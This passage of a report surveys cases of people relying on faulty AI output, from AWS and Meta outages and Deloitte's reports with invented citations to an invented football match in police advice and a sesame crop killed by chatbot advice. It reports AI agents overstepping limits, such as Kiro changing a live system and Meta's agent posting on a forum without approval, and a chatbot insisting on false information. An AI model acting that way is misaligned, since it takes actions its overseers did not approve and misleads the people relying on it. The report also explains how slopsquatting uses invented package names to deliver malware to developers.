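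Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It received no customer inquiries about the disruption. Amazon said Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but this engineer had broader permissions than usual, according to Landymore in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Employees said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It has also added staff training on AI tools, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

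The employees also described an earlier outage, and three of them said it involved Q Developer, an Amazon chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Taking AI advice gives people different chances to prevent a mistake than delegating a task does. The retail engineer could have checked the facts in the recommendation before acting on it, which would have helped. According to their colleagues, the AWS engineers let Kiro work without intervention, so they had no specific proposal to accept or reject. Their decision came earlier, when they let an agent with wide permissions work on a live system. Narrower permissions and a required approval would have helped there.

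The Kiro disruption therefore does not count as over-reliance on advice, though it would under the broader definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use.

### Meta's forum post and Moonwell's price feed

In a March 2026 incident at Meta, a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, The Information reported, citing internal communications and an incident report. An employee then acted on the answer, which was inaccurate. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorised to view.

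Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. Its spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled", according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. The spokesperson also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself, as Futurism's *Panic Stations* noted. This makes the incident a clearer case of over-reliance, because the agent's unauthorised post did no damage until a person followed its advice. Meta has not given a cost for the incident, and the known harm is the exposure and the time staff spent dealing with it.

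The cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell has reported a loss, but the AI's part in it is less certain. Borrowers pledge one digital asset as security for a loan in another. If the security falls too far in value, other users can repay part of the loan and take the security in exchange. The software gets current prices from a component called an oracle. In mid-February 2026, a misconfigured oracle priced a token called cbETH at $1.12, when its market price was about $2,200. Traders and automated programs rushed to take the tokens at the false price.

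Borrowers lost 1,096 of these tokens, and Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in loans it could not recover, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. A news item from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC put the net losses of roughly 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million. Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months. The loan losses and the borrowers' losses may overlap, so adding them together could count some losses twice.

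The error came from a code change submitted by a Moonwell contributor, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. The public record does not show whether Claude or the contributor wrote the faulty part. A security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to a different mispriced asset in November 2025, which suggests a wider weakness in how it tested prices. Comparing the new price with the market price before launch would have exposed an error this large.

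### Do assistants make code less secure?

Programmers can also accept flawed code without any visible failure, because a program can do its job and still let an attacker in. Controlled studies are more informative about these security flaws because researchers can inspect the finished code and compare it with code written without AI.

In an early study at Stanford, Perry and colleagues gave security-related programming tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who used an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Other early experiments had more mixed results. Sandoval and colleagues found that Codex helped 58 students write more correct code and increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, with 25 people and found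 that it improved security only on more complex problems.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises those experiments and reports a newer one with 44 professional developers. Each developer did one task with Copilot and a different one without it, and the researchers varied the order and which task was done with Copilot. The simpler task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's consent. The researchers said they would assess both correctness and security. Developers could search the web during both tasks, but could use AI only in the Copilot condition.

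Copilot made the developers much more productive. On the harder task, 20 of 22 (91%) produced working code with it, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. All 44 completed the simpler task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without.

None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the simpler task, every developer left out the check that the server's name matches its security certificate. Without that check, an attacker with a certificate for another server can intercept the connection. Nineteen developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify a safe one.

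The developers using Copilot accepted insecure code from it, but those working without it wrote code that was just as insecure, so the study gives no evidence that Copilot made security worse. Copilot may still increase the number of insecure programs in use, because it helped more developers produce a program that ran, and one that fails to run is unlikely to reach customers.

Few of the developers realised that anything was wrong. Eight of 44 disagreed that their solution was secure after working alone, and three of 44 disagreed after using Copilot. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished without fixing the existing problems.

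The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer accepted every server certificate as valid, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Copilot fixed this when the developer asked it to double-check.

Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an unsafe or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it did not help with three of the recurring faults. A review by the same assistant can therefore improve the code but leaves errors behind. The experiment used a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, so the rates may be different now.

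Using an assistant may also change when programmers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that they shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it while reviewing code. This could work if they review the code carefully, but it removes one of two chances to notice a flaw.

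### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model can invent a package name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can use one to put malicious code on the computer of every developer who follows the model's suggestion.

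This form of attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models create the opportunity for it, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

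Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models answered the same programming questions, producing 199,840 responses, and Churilov checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The highest rates had fallen sharply since 2024, but the lowest had not improved. Of all responses, 2.2% to 3.4% contained at least one invented name. Every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript.

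All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several products by registering one of them. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names (1.1%). At least one carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had since removed.

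These figures measure the models' errors, not over-reliance, because Churilov did not study how often developers install the suggested packages. The tests also excluded AI agents that can look up a package before using it, and such checks could eliminate many of the errors.

Checking that a package exists is only a partial safeguard, since malicious packages exist too. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names that their detector flagged belonged to real packages, which they describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A developer who searched for one of these names would find a package, so it is more useful to check whether the package comes from the expected project.

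### Learning a new tool with AI help

Programmers need to understand code to notice when an AI system gets it wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial that tested whether using AI hinders that understanding. The trial recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, while the other coded without AI. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

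The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as Anthropic describes it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

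The results varied widely with how people used the AI. Anthropic's researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked it one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
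| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the table cannot show that asking for explanations improves learning. Those who asked may already have been stronger or more curious programmers. The comparison between the two randomised groups is much more reliable, but participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it is unclear whether the gap lasts. The trial also did not test whether people accepted wrong advice. Its evidence on over-reliance is indirect: participants who used AI were afterwards less able than those who did not to find faults in the kind of code they had just produced.

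*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for longer-term effects among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The study had no direct measure of AI use, so it relied on a pattern in users' practice records that suggested it. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The paper suggests that people who qualify for such competitions use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it as a replacement. The study is observational, so some users may instead have turned to AI because their progress had already slowed.

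## What happened when consultants and public bodies put AI errors into reports and decisions?

Errors in a consultant's report can be harder to notice than errors in a court filing, where an opposing lawyer may look up the citations, or in code, where a mistake may make a website fail. Clients often hire a firm because they lack the time or expertise to do the work themselves, which also makes it hard for them to find mistakes. Outsiders such as academics, journalists and internet users have found many of the known errors in documents that governments or firms had put online, but they cannot check reports that stay private.

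The harm from these errors is also harder to measure than in court, where a judge rejects an argument that rests on an invented case. A government can correct the footnotes in a report and go on using it.

### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with legislation and policy. It charged A$440,000 and completed its final report in July 2025.

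Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He concluded at once that it was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the press.

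A journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of false references on August 22, and the department later released the correspondence. Crawford had not written either of the two books attributed to her, one of which Deloitte cited on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to justify design principles for the software, but according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

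The report also summarised a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought against the Australian government. Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that Deloitte misspelt the judge's name and included an invented quotation from her.

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of September 2, 2025, which the Department of Finance has released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Just before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of the Amato case, and completing and formatting draft citations for a list of sources. Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against the sources, and their review caught some errors but missed others.

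The errors may have gone unnoticed because both tasks look clerical, but an LLM can hallucinate while completing a citation. The Carney citation fits this explanation well, because the author, journal, year and issue were right and only the title was wrong. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books.

Rudge doubted that the original statements had ever been based on particular sources. He said Deloitte had replaced a single false reference with five to eight new ones in the corrected version, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*. If the AI had only garbled a real citation, Deloitte could have restored it. But Deloitte may also have added extra references to be safe, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

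Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that nobody had told her department that the cause was AI. She also demanded the return of the final instalment, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. The instalment was A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, which some news reports rounded to A$98,000. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought that Deloitte should repay the full price.

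The department published a corrected report on October 3. It omitted the invented quotation and 14 of the 141 works in the original reference list. Deloitte also added a disclosure about the AI tool that had analysed the code. Jacobs thought that tool had produced the false references, but Deloitte had blamed the separate work on citations. Deloitte's letter listing the changes did not mention any disclosure of that work.

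Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology on October 14 that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The Deloitte case meets all four conditions for costly over-reliance. The firm admitted that the AI output was wrong and that it had used this output in the report, and it lost part of its fee. A library search for each cited work would have exposed the invented ones.

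### Three more Deloitte reports

Deloitte has also faced complaints about reports for public bodies in Canada, Western Australia and New Zealand.

| Client | Price | Deloitte's account of its AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Just under C$1.6 million | Supported "a small number of research citations" | Deloitte promised corrections; no refund announced by late November 2025 |
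| Western Australia | A$166,000 | Gathering research, summarising and proofreading | State demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months |
| Wellington City Council | NZ$435,000 | Uses AI tools "where appropriate" | Deloitte stands by the report |

The Canadian report was a 526-page plan for dealing with a shortage of nurses and doctors. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers, some as evidence on cost-effectiveness (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). It also credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was listed as an author of one nonexistent paper, but had worked with only three of the six listed co-authors.

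In Western Australia, Deloitte wrote a report comparing the costs and benefits of several ways to merge three universities. In October 2026, a Reddit user and then other critics pointed out invented references in the report, according to *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Deloitte called the errors minor. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reported that the government ordered changes.

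The Guardian then found wrong totals in an appendix. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* gives the figures, in millions of Australian dollars:

| Scenario | Costs up to the merger | Costs afterwards | Correct total | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and the University of Western Australia, high cost | 514 | 145 | 659 | 399 |
| All three universities, low cost | 396 | 116 | 512 | 823 |

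One web link in the report contained data showing that the link came from ChatGPT. Together with Deloitte's disclosure, this makes AI the likely source of the invented references. It is less clear whether AI caused the wrong totals, because none of the uses Deloitte disclosed involved adding up costs, and a person can easily copy the wrong figure from a spreadsheet. Deloitte had not yet paid the refund when the state announced the suspension, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

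The errors in Deloitte's report for Wellington City Council are well documented, but the evidence that AI caused them is weak. Deloitte reported in November 2025 that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. A council paper later found that Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever their hours, assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate, and double-counted current employees and vacant roles. In September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, said on the radio that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, according to Wong (2026), in *Mayor*. Little did not identify those parts, and his office referred questions to the council paper. People make all of these mistakes without AI, so the mayor's statement remains an allegation.

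### Reports by EY, KPMG and PwC

Deloitte's three main rivals have also published reports containing false material. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the errors in all three cases. It gains publicity from such findings, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. Its conclusion that AI invented the material is harder to confirm.

EY's Canadian firm published a report on loyalty programmes that cited a nonexistent study by McKinsey, another consulting firm. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, GPTZero traced the reference to a finance blog that had cited the same study months earlier, and concluded that EY's research tool had copied it. A quick web search might therefore have seemed to confirm that the study was real, and someone at EY would have had to look for the study itself to find the error. EY withdrew the report and said it was not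 connected to any client project, according to The Indian Express.

In a KPMG study of AI agents, only 5 of 45 citations led to real sources. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from the Japanese railway JR East as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the release did not mention AI. KPMG also misquoted its own survey from the same month, reporting that 55% of chief executives considered AI an investment priority when the figure was 71%.

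PwC's Middle East firm promoted a product called Citizen Pulse and named four national governments as users. GPTZero found no trace of the product outside PwC's report. It also tested three chatbots, and they repeated false information from a PwC document as fact, so a firm's errors can spread to researchers who use chatbots.

EY said it was reviewing how it came to publish its report, and PwC said it was updating citations. According to Infobae, EY, PwC and KPMG have not admitted that AI produced the errors. The reports also fit the definition of costly over-reliance less well than Deloitte's. EY and PwC were promoting their own services, so they had no client fee to repay, and neither Infobae nor The Indian Express names anyone who lost money by relying on the reports.

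### Do false citations affect the findings?

Deloitte has stood by its conclusions in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Both of its Australian clients have repeated that the errors did not change the findings, though Western Australia's government said only that it had been told so.

A report's conclusion can still hold when some of its citations are wrong. If a source exists and supports the statement, a mistake in its title or page number doesn't affect the conclusion. An invented source does little more harm if the firm can cite good evidence for the same point instead. A false citation undermines a conclusion if it was the only evidence, if a number from it went into a calculation, or if it misstates a law that the report applies. To find out, someone has to remove the false material and everything that depends on it, then see whether the conclusion still follows.

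Much of the Australian welfare review would probably pass this test. Deloitte based it on a comparison of the system's code with rules and policies, and that comparison does not depend on Crawford's books. The misstatement of the Amato case is more serious. Rudge argued that the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, and a misstated judgment in such an audit can change what counts as lawful. Deloitte rewrote its summary of the case but did not change its recommendations.

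Rudge also objected to using AI in the code analysis, which he called a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". The department had agreed to this in advance, so the criticism about disclosure applies to the public version of the report. The errors Deloitte has identified are in the citations and the court summary. A mistake in the code analysis would be much more damaging than a false footnote, because the main findings depend on that analysis.

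Correcting the citations in Deloitte's Newfoundland and Labrador report may not be enough. If Deloitte drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from papers that don't exist, it needs to find real studies with similar results or do a new analysis. In its statement to Fortune, Deloitte mentioned only citation corrections.

If Deloitte's model added the costs correctly and someone copied the totals wrongly into the appendix, the results of the Western Australian study still stand. But the printed totals could mislead readers, because they make the high-cost merger of two universities look less than half as expensive as the low-cost merger of all three. With the correct totals, the two-university merger is A$147 million more expensive. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, said that errors on this scale undermine confidence in the whole study. He suggested the state might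 need a new report or a full manual review.

In Wellington, Deloitte stood by its report even though the main number was wrong. The council paper put a more accurate figure for excess staff at 284, 46 (14%) fewer than Deloitte's, without correcting for other doubtful assumptions. Of the four reports, this one has the clearest error in a finding but the weakest evidence of AI use, and the error may have nothing to do with AI.

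The assurances about the other reports come from people with a stake in them. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that cleared the Australian welfare report. The employment department had already started to act on the urgent findings, and Western Australia is still pursuing the merger. Both clients demanded money back, so they did not simply side with Deloitte, but a fresh analysis by an outside expert would be much better evidence than these assurances.

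Deloitte's defence implies that the 14 works it deleted had not supported the report's recommendations, since none of the recommendations changed. Rudge said Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. A reader who learns that nobody opened some of the sources has good reason to doubt the parts of the report that are harder to check.

### An invented football match

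Public bodies can also put AI errors into their own decisions. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which the city council convenes to advise on event safety, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The police wanted to exclude the visiting fans, largely because of violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The group agreed to a ban on October 16.

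The decision drew heavy public criticism, and the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider it on October 24. In that report, the police said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that someone involved told the chief inspector of constabulary that the police had got the match from Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

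The head of the force, Chief Constable Craig Guildford, twice gave Parliament a different explanation. On December 1 he told MPs that the reference came from "social media scraping". On January 6, 2026 he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled MPs intentionally, because colleagues had not told him about Copilot. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him about AI at the first hearing.

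The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report for the meeting eight days later. Other AI output had reached the group earlier, in a letter about the violence in Amsterdam that the police sent the chair on October 10. The letter made questionable claims, including that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of these claims came from an AI search, but did not specify which. Dutch police told Cooke that only one person was thrown into the water, a Maccabi supporter, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group.

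Even so, AI was at most one cause of the ban. The police had strong intelligence that some people in Birmingham were urging others to arm themselves before the match. They also gave great weight to a remark by Dutch police, who said they would never want Maccabi back. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only one, the West Ham match, to AI. Guildford called another, the claim that 5,000 officers were on duty in Amsterdam, a "professional assumption".

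Most of the inaccuracies exaggerated Maccabi fans' role in the violence. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, had influenced the advice. AI can reinforce this bias. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT only for cases that supported his side in *Mata v. Avianca*, and police officers who already saw the fans as dangerous had little reason to question output that matched their view.

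Checking West Ham's past results would have exposed the invented match in minutes. The force had an intelligence unit that could have verified the report, but some of the material never passed through it. The Safety Advisory Group also missed the errors. The committee criticised the group's members for failing to challenge the police even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

The ban stayed in place, so Maccabi's fans missed the match on November 6. On January 14, 2026, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, as UnHerd (2026) reported. By January 16 he had announced his retirement, and the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it would keep examining his actions.

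In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force also damaged its relations with local Jewish residents, but mainly through the ban and its failure to consult them beforehand.

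### The strike on a school in Minab

In a more serious case, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, but AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

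Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the system gave wrong output about the school or whether anyone acted on it. If the underlying intelligence was out of date, officers working without AI might have chosen the same target.

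## What happened when people followed AI advice on repairs, crops, tax and health?

In July 2026 a farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, killed 24.7 acres of his sesame seedlings with a weedkiller that a chatbot had recommended. The lawyers, engineers and consultants in the earlier cases had the training to find the errors themselves, but the farmer was using the chatbot in place of an expert, as many people do when they represent themselves in court, fix their own cars or work out their own tax. No judge or client writes a report when these people make mistakes, so their losses seldom become public, and many of the stories that circulate have only one person's account as evidence.

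### A sesame field in Anhui

凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Chinese outlet Litchi News, reports that the farmer, a 67-year-old named Wu, had started using the app more than a year earlier. He doubted it at first, but its answers on when to spray and fertilise seemed sound, and he gradually came to follow it completely. 新浪网's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

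On July 10 Wu asked how to deal with the weeds and insects in his field. A reporter who read the saved conversation found a complete plan for spraying by drone, with two herbicides (haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen) and two insecticides (thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate). Wu followed the plan, and the next day the weeds were dying, but the sesame was dying faster.

The fomesafen caused the damage. Farmers use it mainly on soybean fields to kill broadleaf weeds, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* points out. Farm technicians told the Litchi reporter that some other crops can survive fomesafen if the farmer sprays only the weeds, but that spraying a whole field will kill the crop.

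The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan, which IBTimes UK converts to $22,200. Neither article explains whether this is the value of the expected harvest or the money Wu had already spent on the field.

Some details changed as the story spread. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* called the herbicide "flusulfasulfaether", a garbled translation, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekaya güvenen çiftçi 25 dönümlük ürününü kaybetti* named a different chemical. The field measured 150 mu (a Chinese unit of area), or about 25 acres. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that gives the area as 150 acres, six times the real figure.

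Wu's loss meets all four conditions for costly over-reliance: the conversation contains the wrong recommendation, he acted on it, the crop died, and he could easily have checked the advice first. Anhui has a public hotline, 12316, that connects farmers with agricultural technicians, and local technicians will visit a field. A trial on a small patch would have revealed the problem within a day.

### Claims against the chatbot's operator

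Wu had never noticed the small print at the top of his conversation, which warned that AI output might be wrong and needed checking. He believes a caution in the plan itself would have saved his crop. A customer service representative told Litchi News that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. The representative recorded Wu's loss and promised to look for the source of the error. IBTimes UK found no confirmation that Wu had been compensated.

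An earlier Chinese ruling suggests that Wu would struggle to win a lawsuit. *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责* (顾, 2026) describes what the newspaper calls the country's first case over an AI hallucination. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided it in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about university applications. The chatbot gave false information, insisted it was correct and offered 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. Liang sued the operator for 9,999 yuan.

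The court classed generative AI as a service, not a product, which matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The court also found that the operator had adequately warned users of the app's limits and that Liang had not proved any actual loss. Wu has a dead crop as evidence of his loss, but the operator could point to a similar warning.

Doubao's terms of use make users responsible for the consequences of acting on its output. 凤凰网's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) reports two lawsuits against its operator. One user cancelled a flight after Doubao's output gave the cancellation fee as 5%. The fee was actually 40%, which cost him 600 yuan. He had not checked it on the airline's website. Doubao then generated a written promise to repay him, but he received no money.

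The other plaintiff, Shi, buried his mother on a date that Doubao had called auspicious but later called inauspicious. He argues that the terms unfairly shift responsibility onto users, while the operator denies any fault. Whatever the court decides, his case does not meet this report's definition of costly over-reliance, because nothing connects the burial date to the road accident that his family blames on it.

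### Car repairs

Several companies have asked mechanics to judge a chatbot's advice. FixMyCar, a British company that works with garages, asked ChatGPT about a grinding sound when changing gear, a knocking sound while driving and a smell of burning rubber. Inderjit Matharu, a London mechanic, reviewed the answers for the company. According to Garage Talk's *Can we trust AI with car repair diagnosis and advice?*, he found them broadly accurate and saw nothing "inherently inaccurate or dangerous" in them.

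However, Matharu did not think ChatGPT was suitable for guiding people through their own repairs. Some of the checks it suggested, such as evaluating the clutch, need proper tools and experience. He judged lists of possible causes rather than the diagnosis of a particular car with a known fault, so the test does not show how often ChatGPT finds the right cause.

FixMyCar also ran two polls. In the first, 16% of more than 2,500 drivers visiting its website had used AI in the past year to get information about car problems or repairs. Visitors to a repair website are more likely than other drivers to have a fault to ask about. The Australian motoring organisation RACQ found a similar rate of use, 14.2% of the members it surveyed, according to WhichCar. FixMyCar's second poll was not limited to AI users. In it, 20% of more than 950 drivers believed they could fully trust ChatGPT's advice on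 repairs and maintenance, 33% were unsure and 12% fully distrusted it.

A mechanic named Singer compared ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot for Scrap Car Comparison, another British company. He told Auto Express that the answers were "much better than I had expected" and would not cause users problems. But some answers encouraged people to do the repair themselves, and he warned that AI could give motorists "a false sense of confidence".

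*Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* (Schmid, 2026) describes how the YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service used ChatGPT to diagnose a 2016 Honda Civic that would not start. ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new ignition switch. It had not suggested measuring the voltage on the wire that feeds the switch, an omission that would be hard to notice just by reading its answers. If no power is reaching the switch, perhaps because of a faulty fuse, a new one will not help and the owner will have wasted the money.

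Motor1 reported an unverified story about a customer who paid for a part that fixed nothing. In *Man Gets AutoZone Car Code. Then He Tries To Skip The Mechanic*, Gatollari describes a TikTok video in which a mechanic re-enacts a conversation with a truck owner. AutoZone, a car parts chain, had suggested to the owner that the cam sensor was faulty. He found a long list of possible causes online, and ChatGPT also picked the sensor. He refused to pay for a diagnosis and insisted on a new sensor, which made no difference.

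The only evidence for this is the mechanic's own performance. Even if it is accurate, the owner might have bought the sensor without ChatGPT, because AutoZone had suggested it first.

Another unverified story comes from a tractor repairer named Micah, who posts on Instagram and TikTok. He says he found the top of a customer's engine in pieces and sent photographs, but the customer trusted a chatbot's diagnosis of an electrical fault, which called for parts that do not exist, and took the tractor elsewhere. Micah is the only source, and Attack of the Fanboy could not verify his account. There was no known loss, since Micah did not carry out the chatbot's repair.

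No invoice, insurer's record or official report supports either story. A mechanic's video can show that such misunderstandings are plausible, but it isn't reliable evidence of how often they happen or what they cost.

### Home repairs and the cost of ordinary mistakes

Better figures exist for the cost of botched home repairs, but they are not specific to AI advice. The insurer Allianz UK pays an average of more than £2,100 for accidental damage, according to Claims Mag (2025). Its largest claim for DIY damage, more than £14,600, came from a policyholder who drilled through a central heating pipe. ConsumerAffairs' *The DIY home mistakes that could cost you thousands* reports that 1,007 US homeowners surveyed by the retailer SupplyHouse in July 2026 had spent an average of $1,852 fixing a costly DIY mistake.

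These figures are a useful baseline, because people were damaging their homes during repairs long before chatbots existed. AI advice adds to the losses only if it is worse than whatever the person would otherwise have followed. The alternative is often not professional advice, as 41% of the homeowners in the SupplyHouse survey had trusted their own instincts or an online video over a licensed expert. AI may also have played little part in British home repairs so far. *DIY disasters cost UK homeowners, but AI not the preferred solution* (Araullo, 2025) reports that only 1% of respondents to the Allianz survey would turn to AI for advice on jobs around the home.

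### How much do people save?

American Trucks, which sells vehicle parts, surveyed 1,000 vehicle owners about using AI for repairs. Of those who had used it, 64% said it led to a successful repair, about half of them on the first try. Another 17% said the advice failed entirely. The average saving was $115 per repair compared with going to a mechanic, and 8% of respondents reported saving more than $1,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *More drivers are using AI for car repairs*.

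The owners estimated these savings themselves, and the sponsor benefits when people do their own repairs. Owners may also be wrong that a repair worked, especially on brakes or other parts that can fail later.

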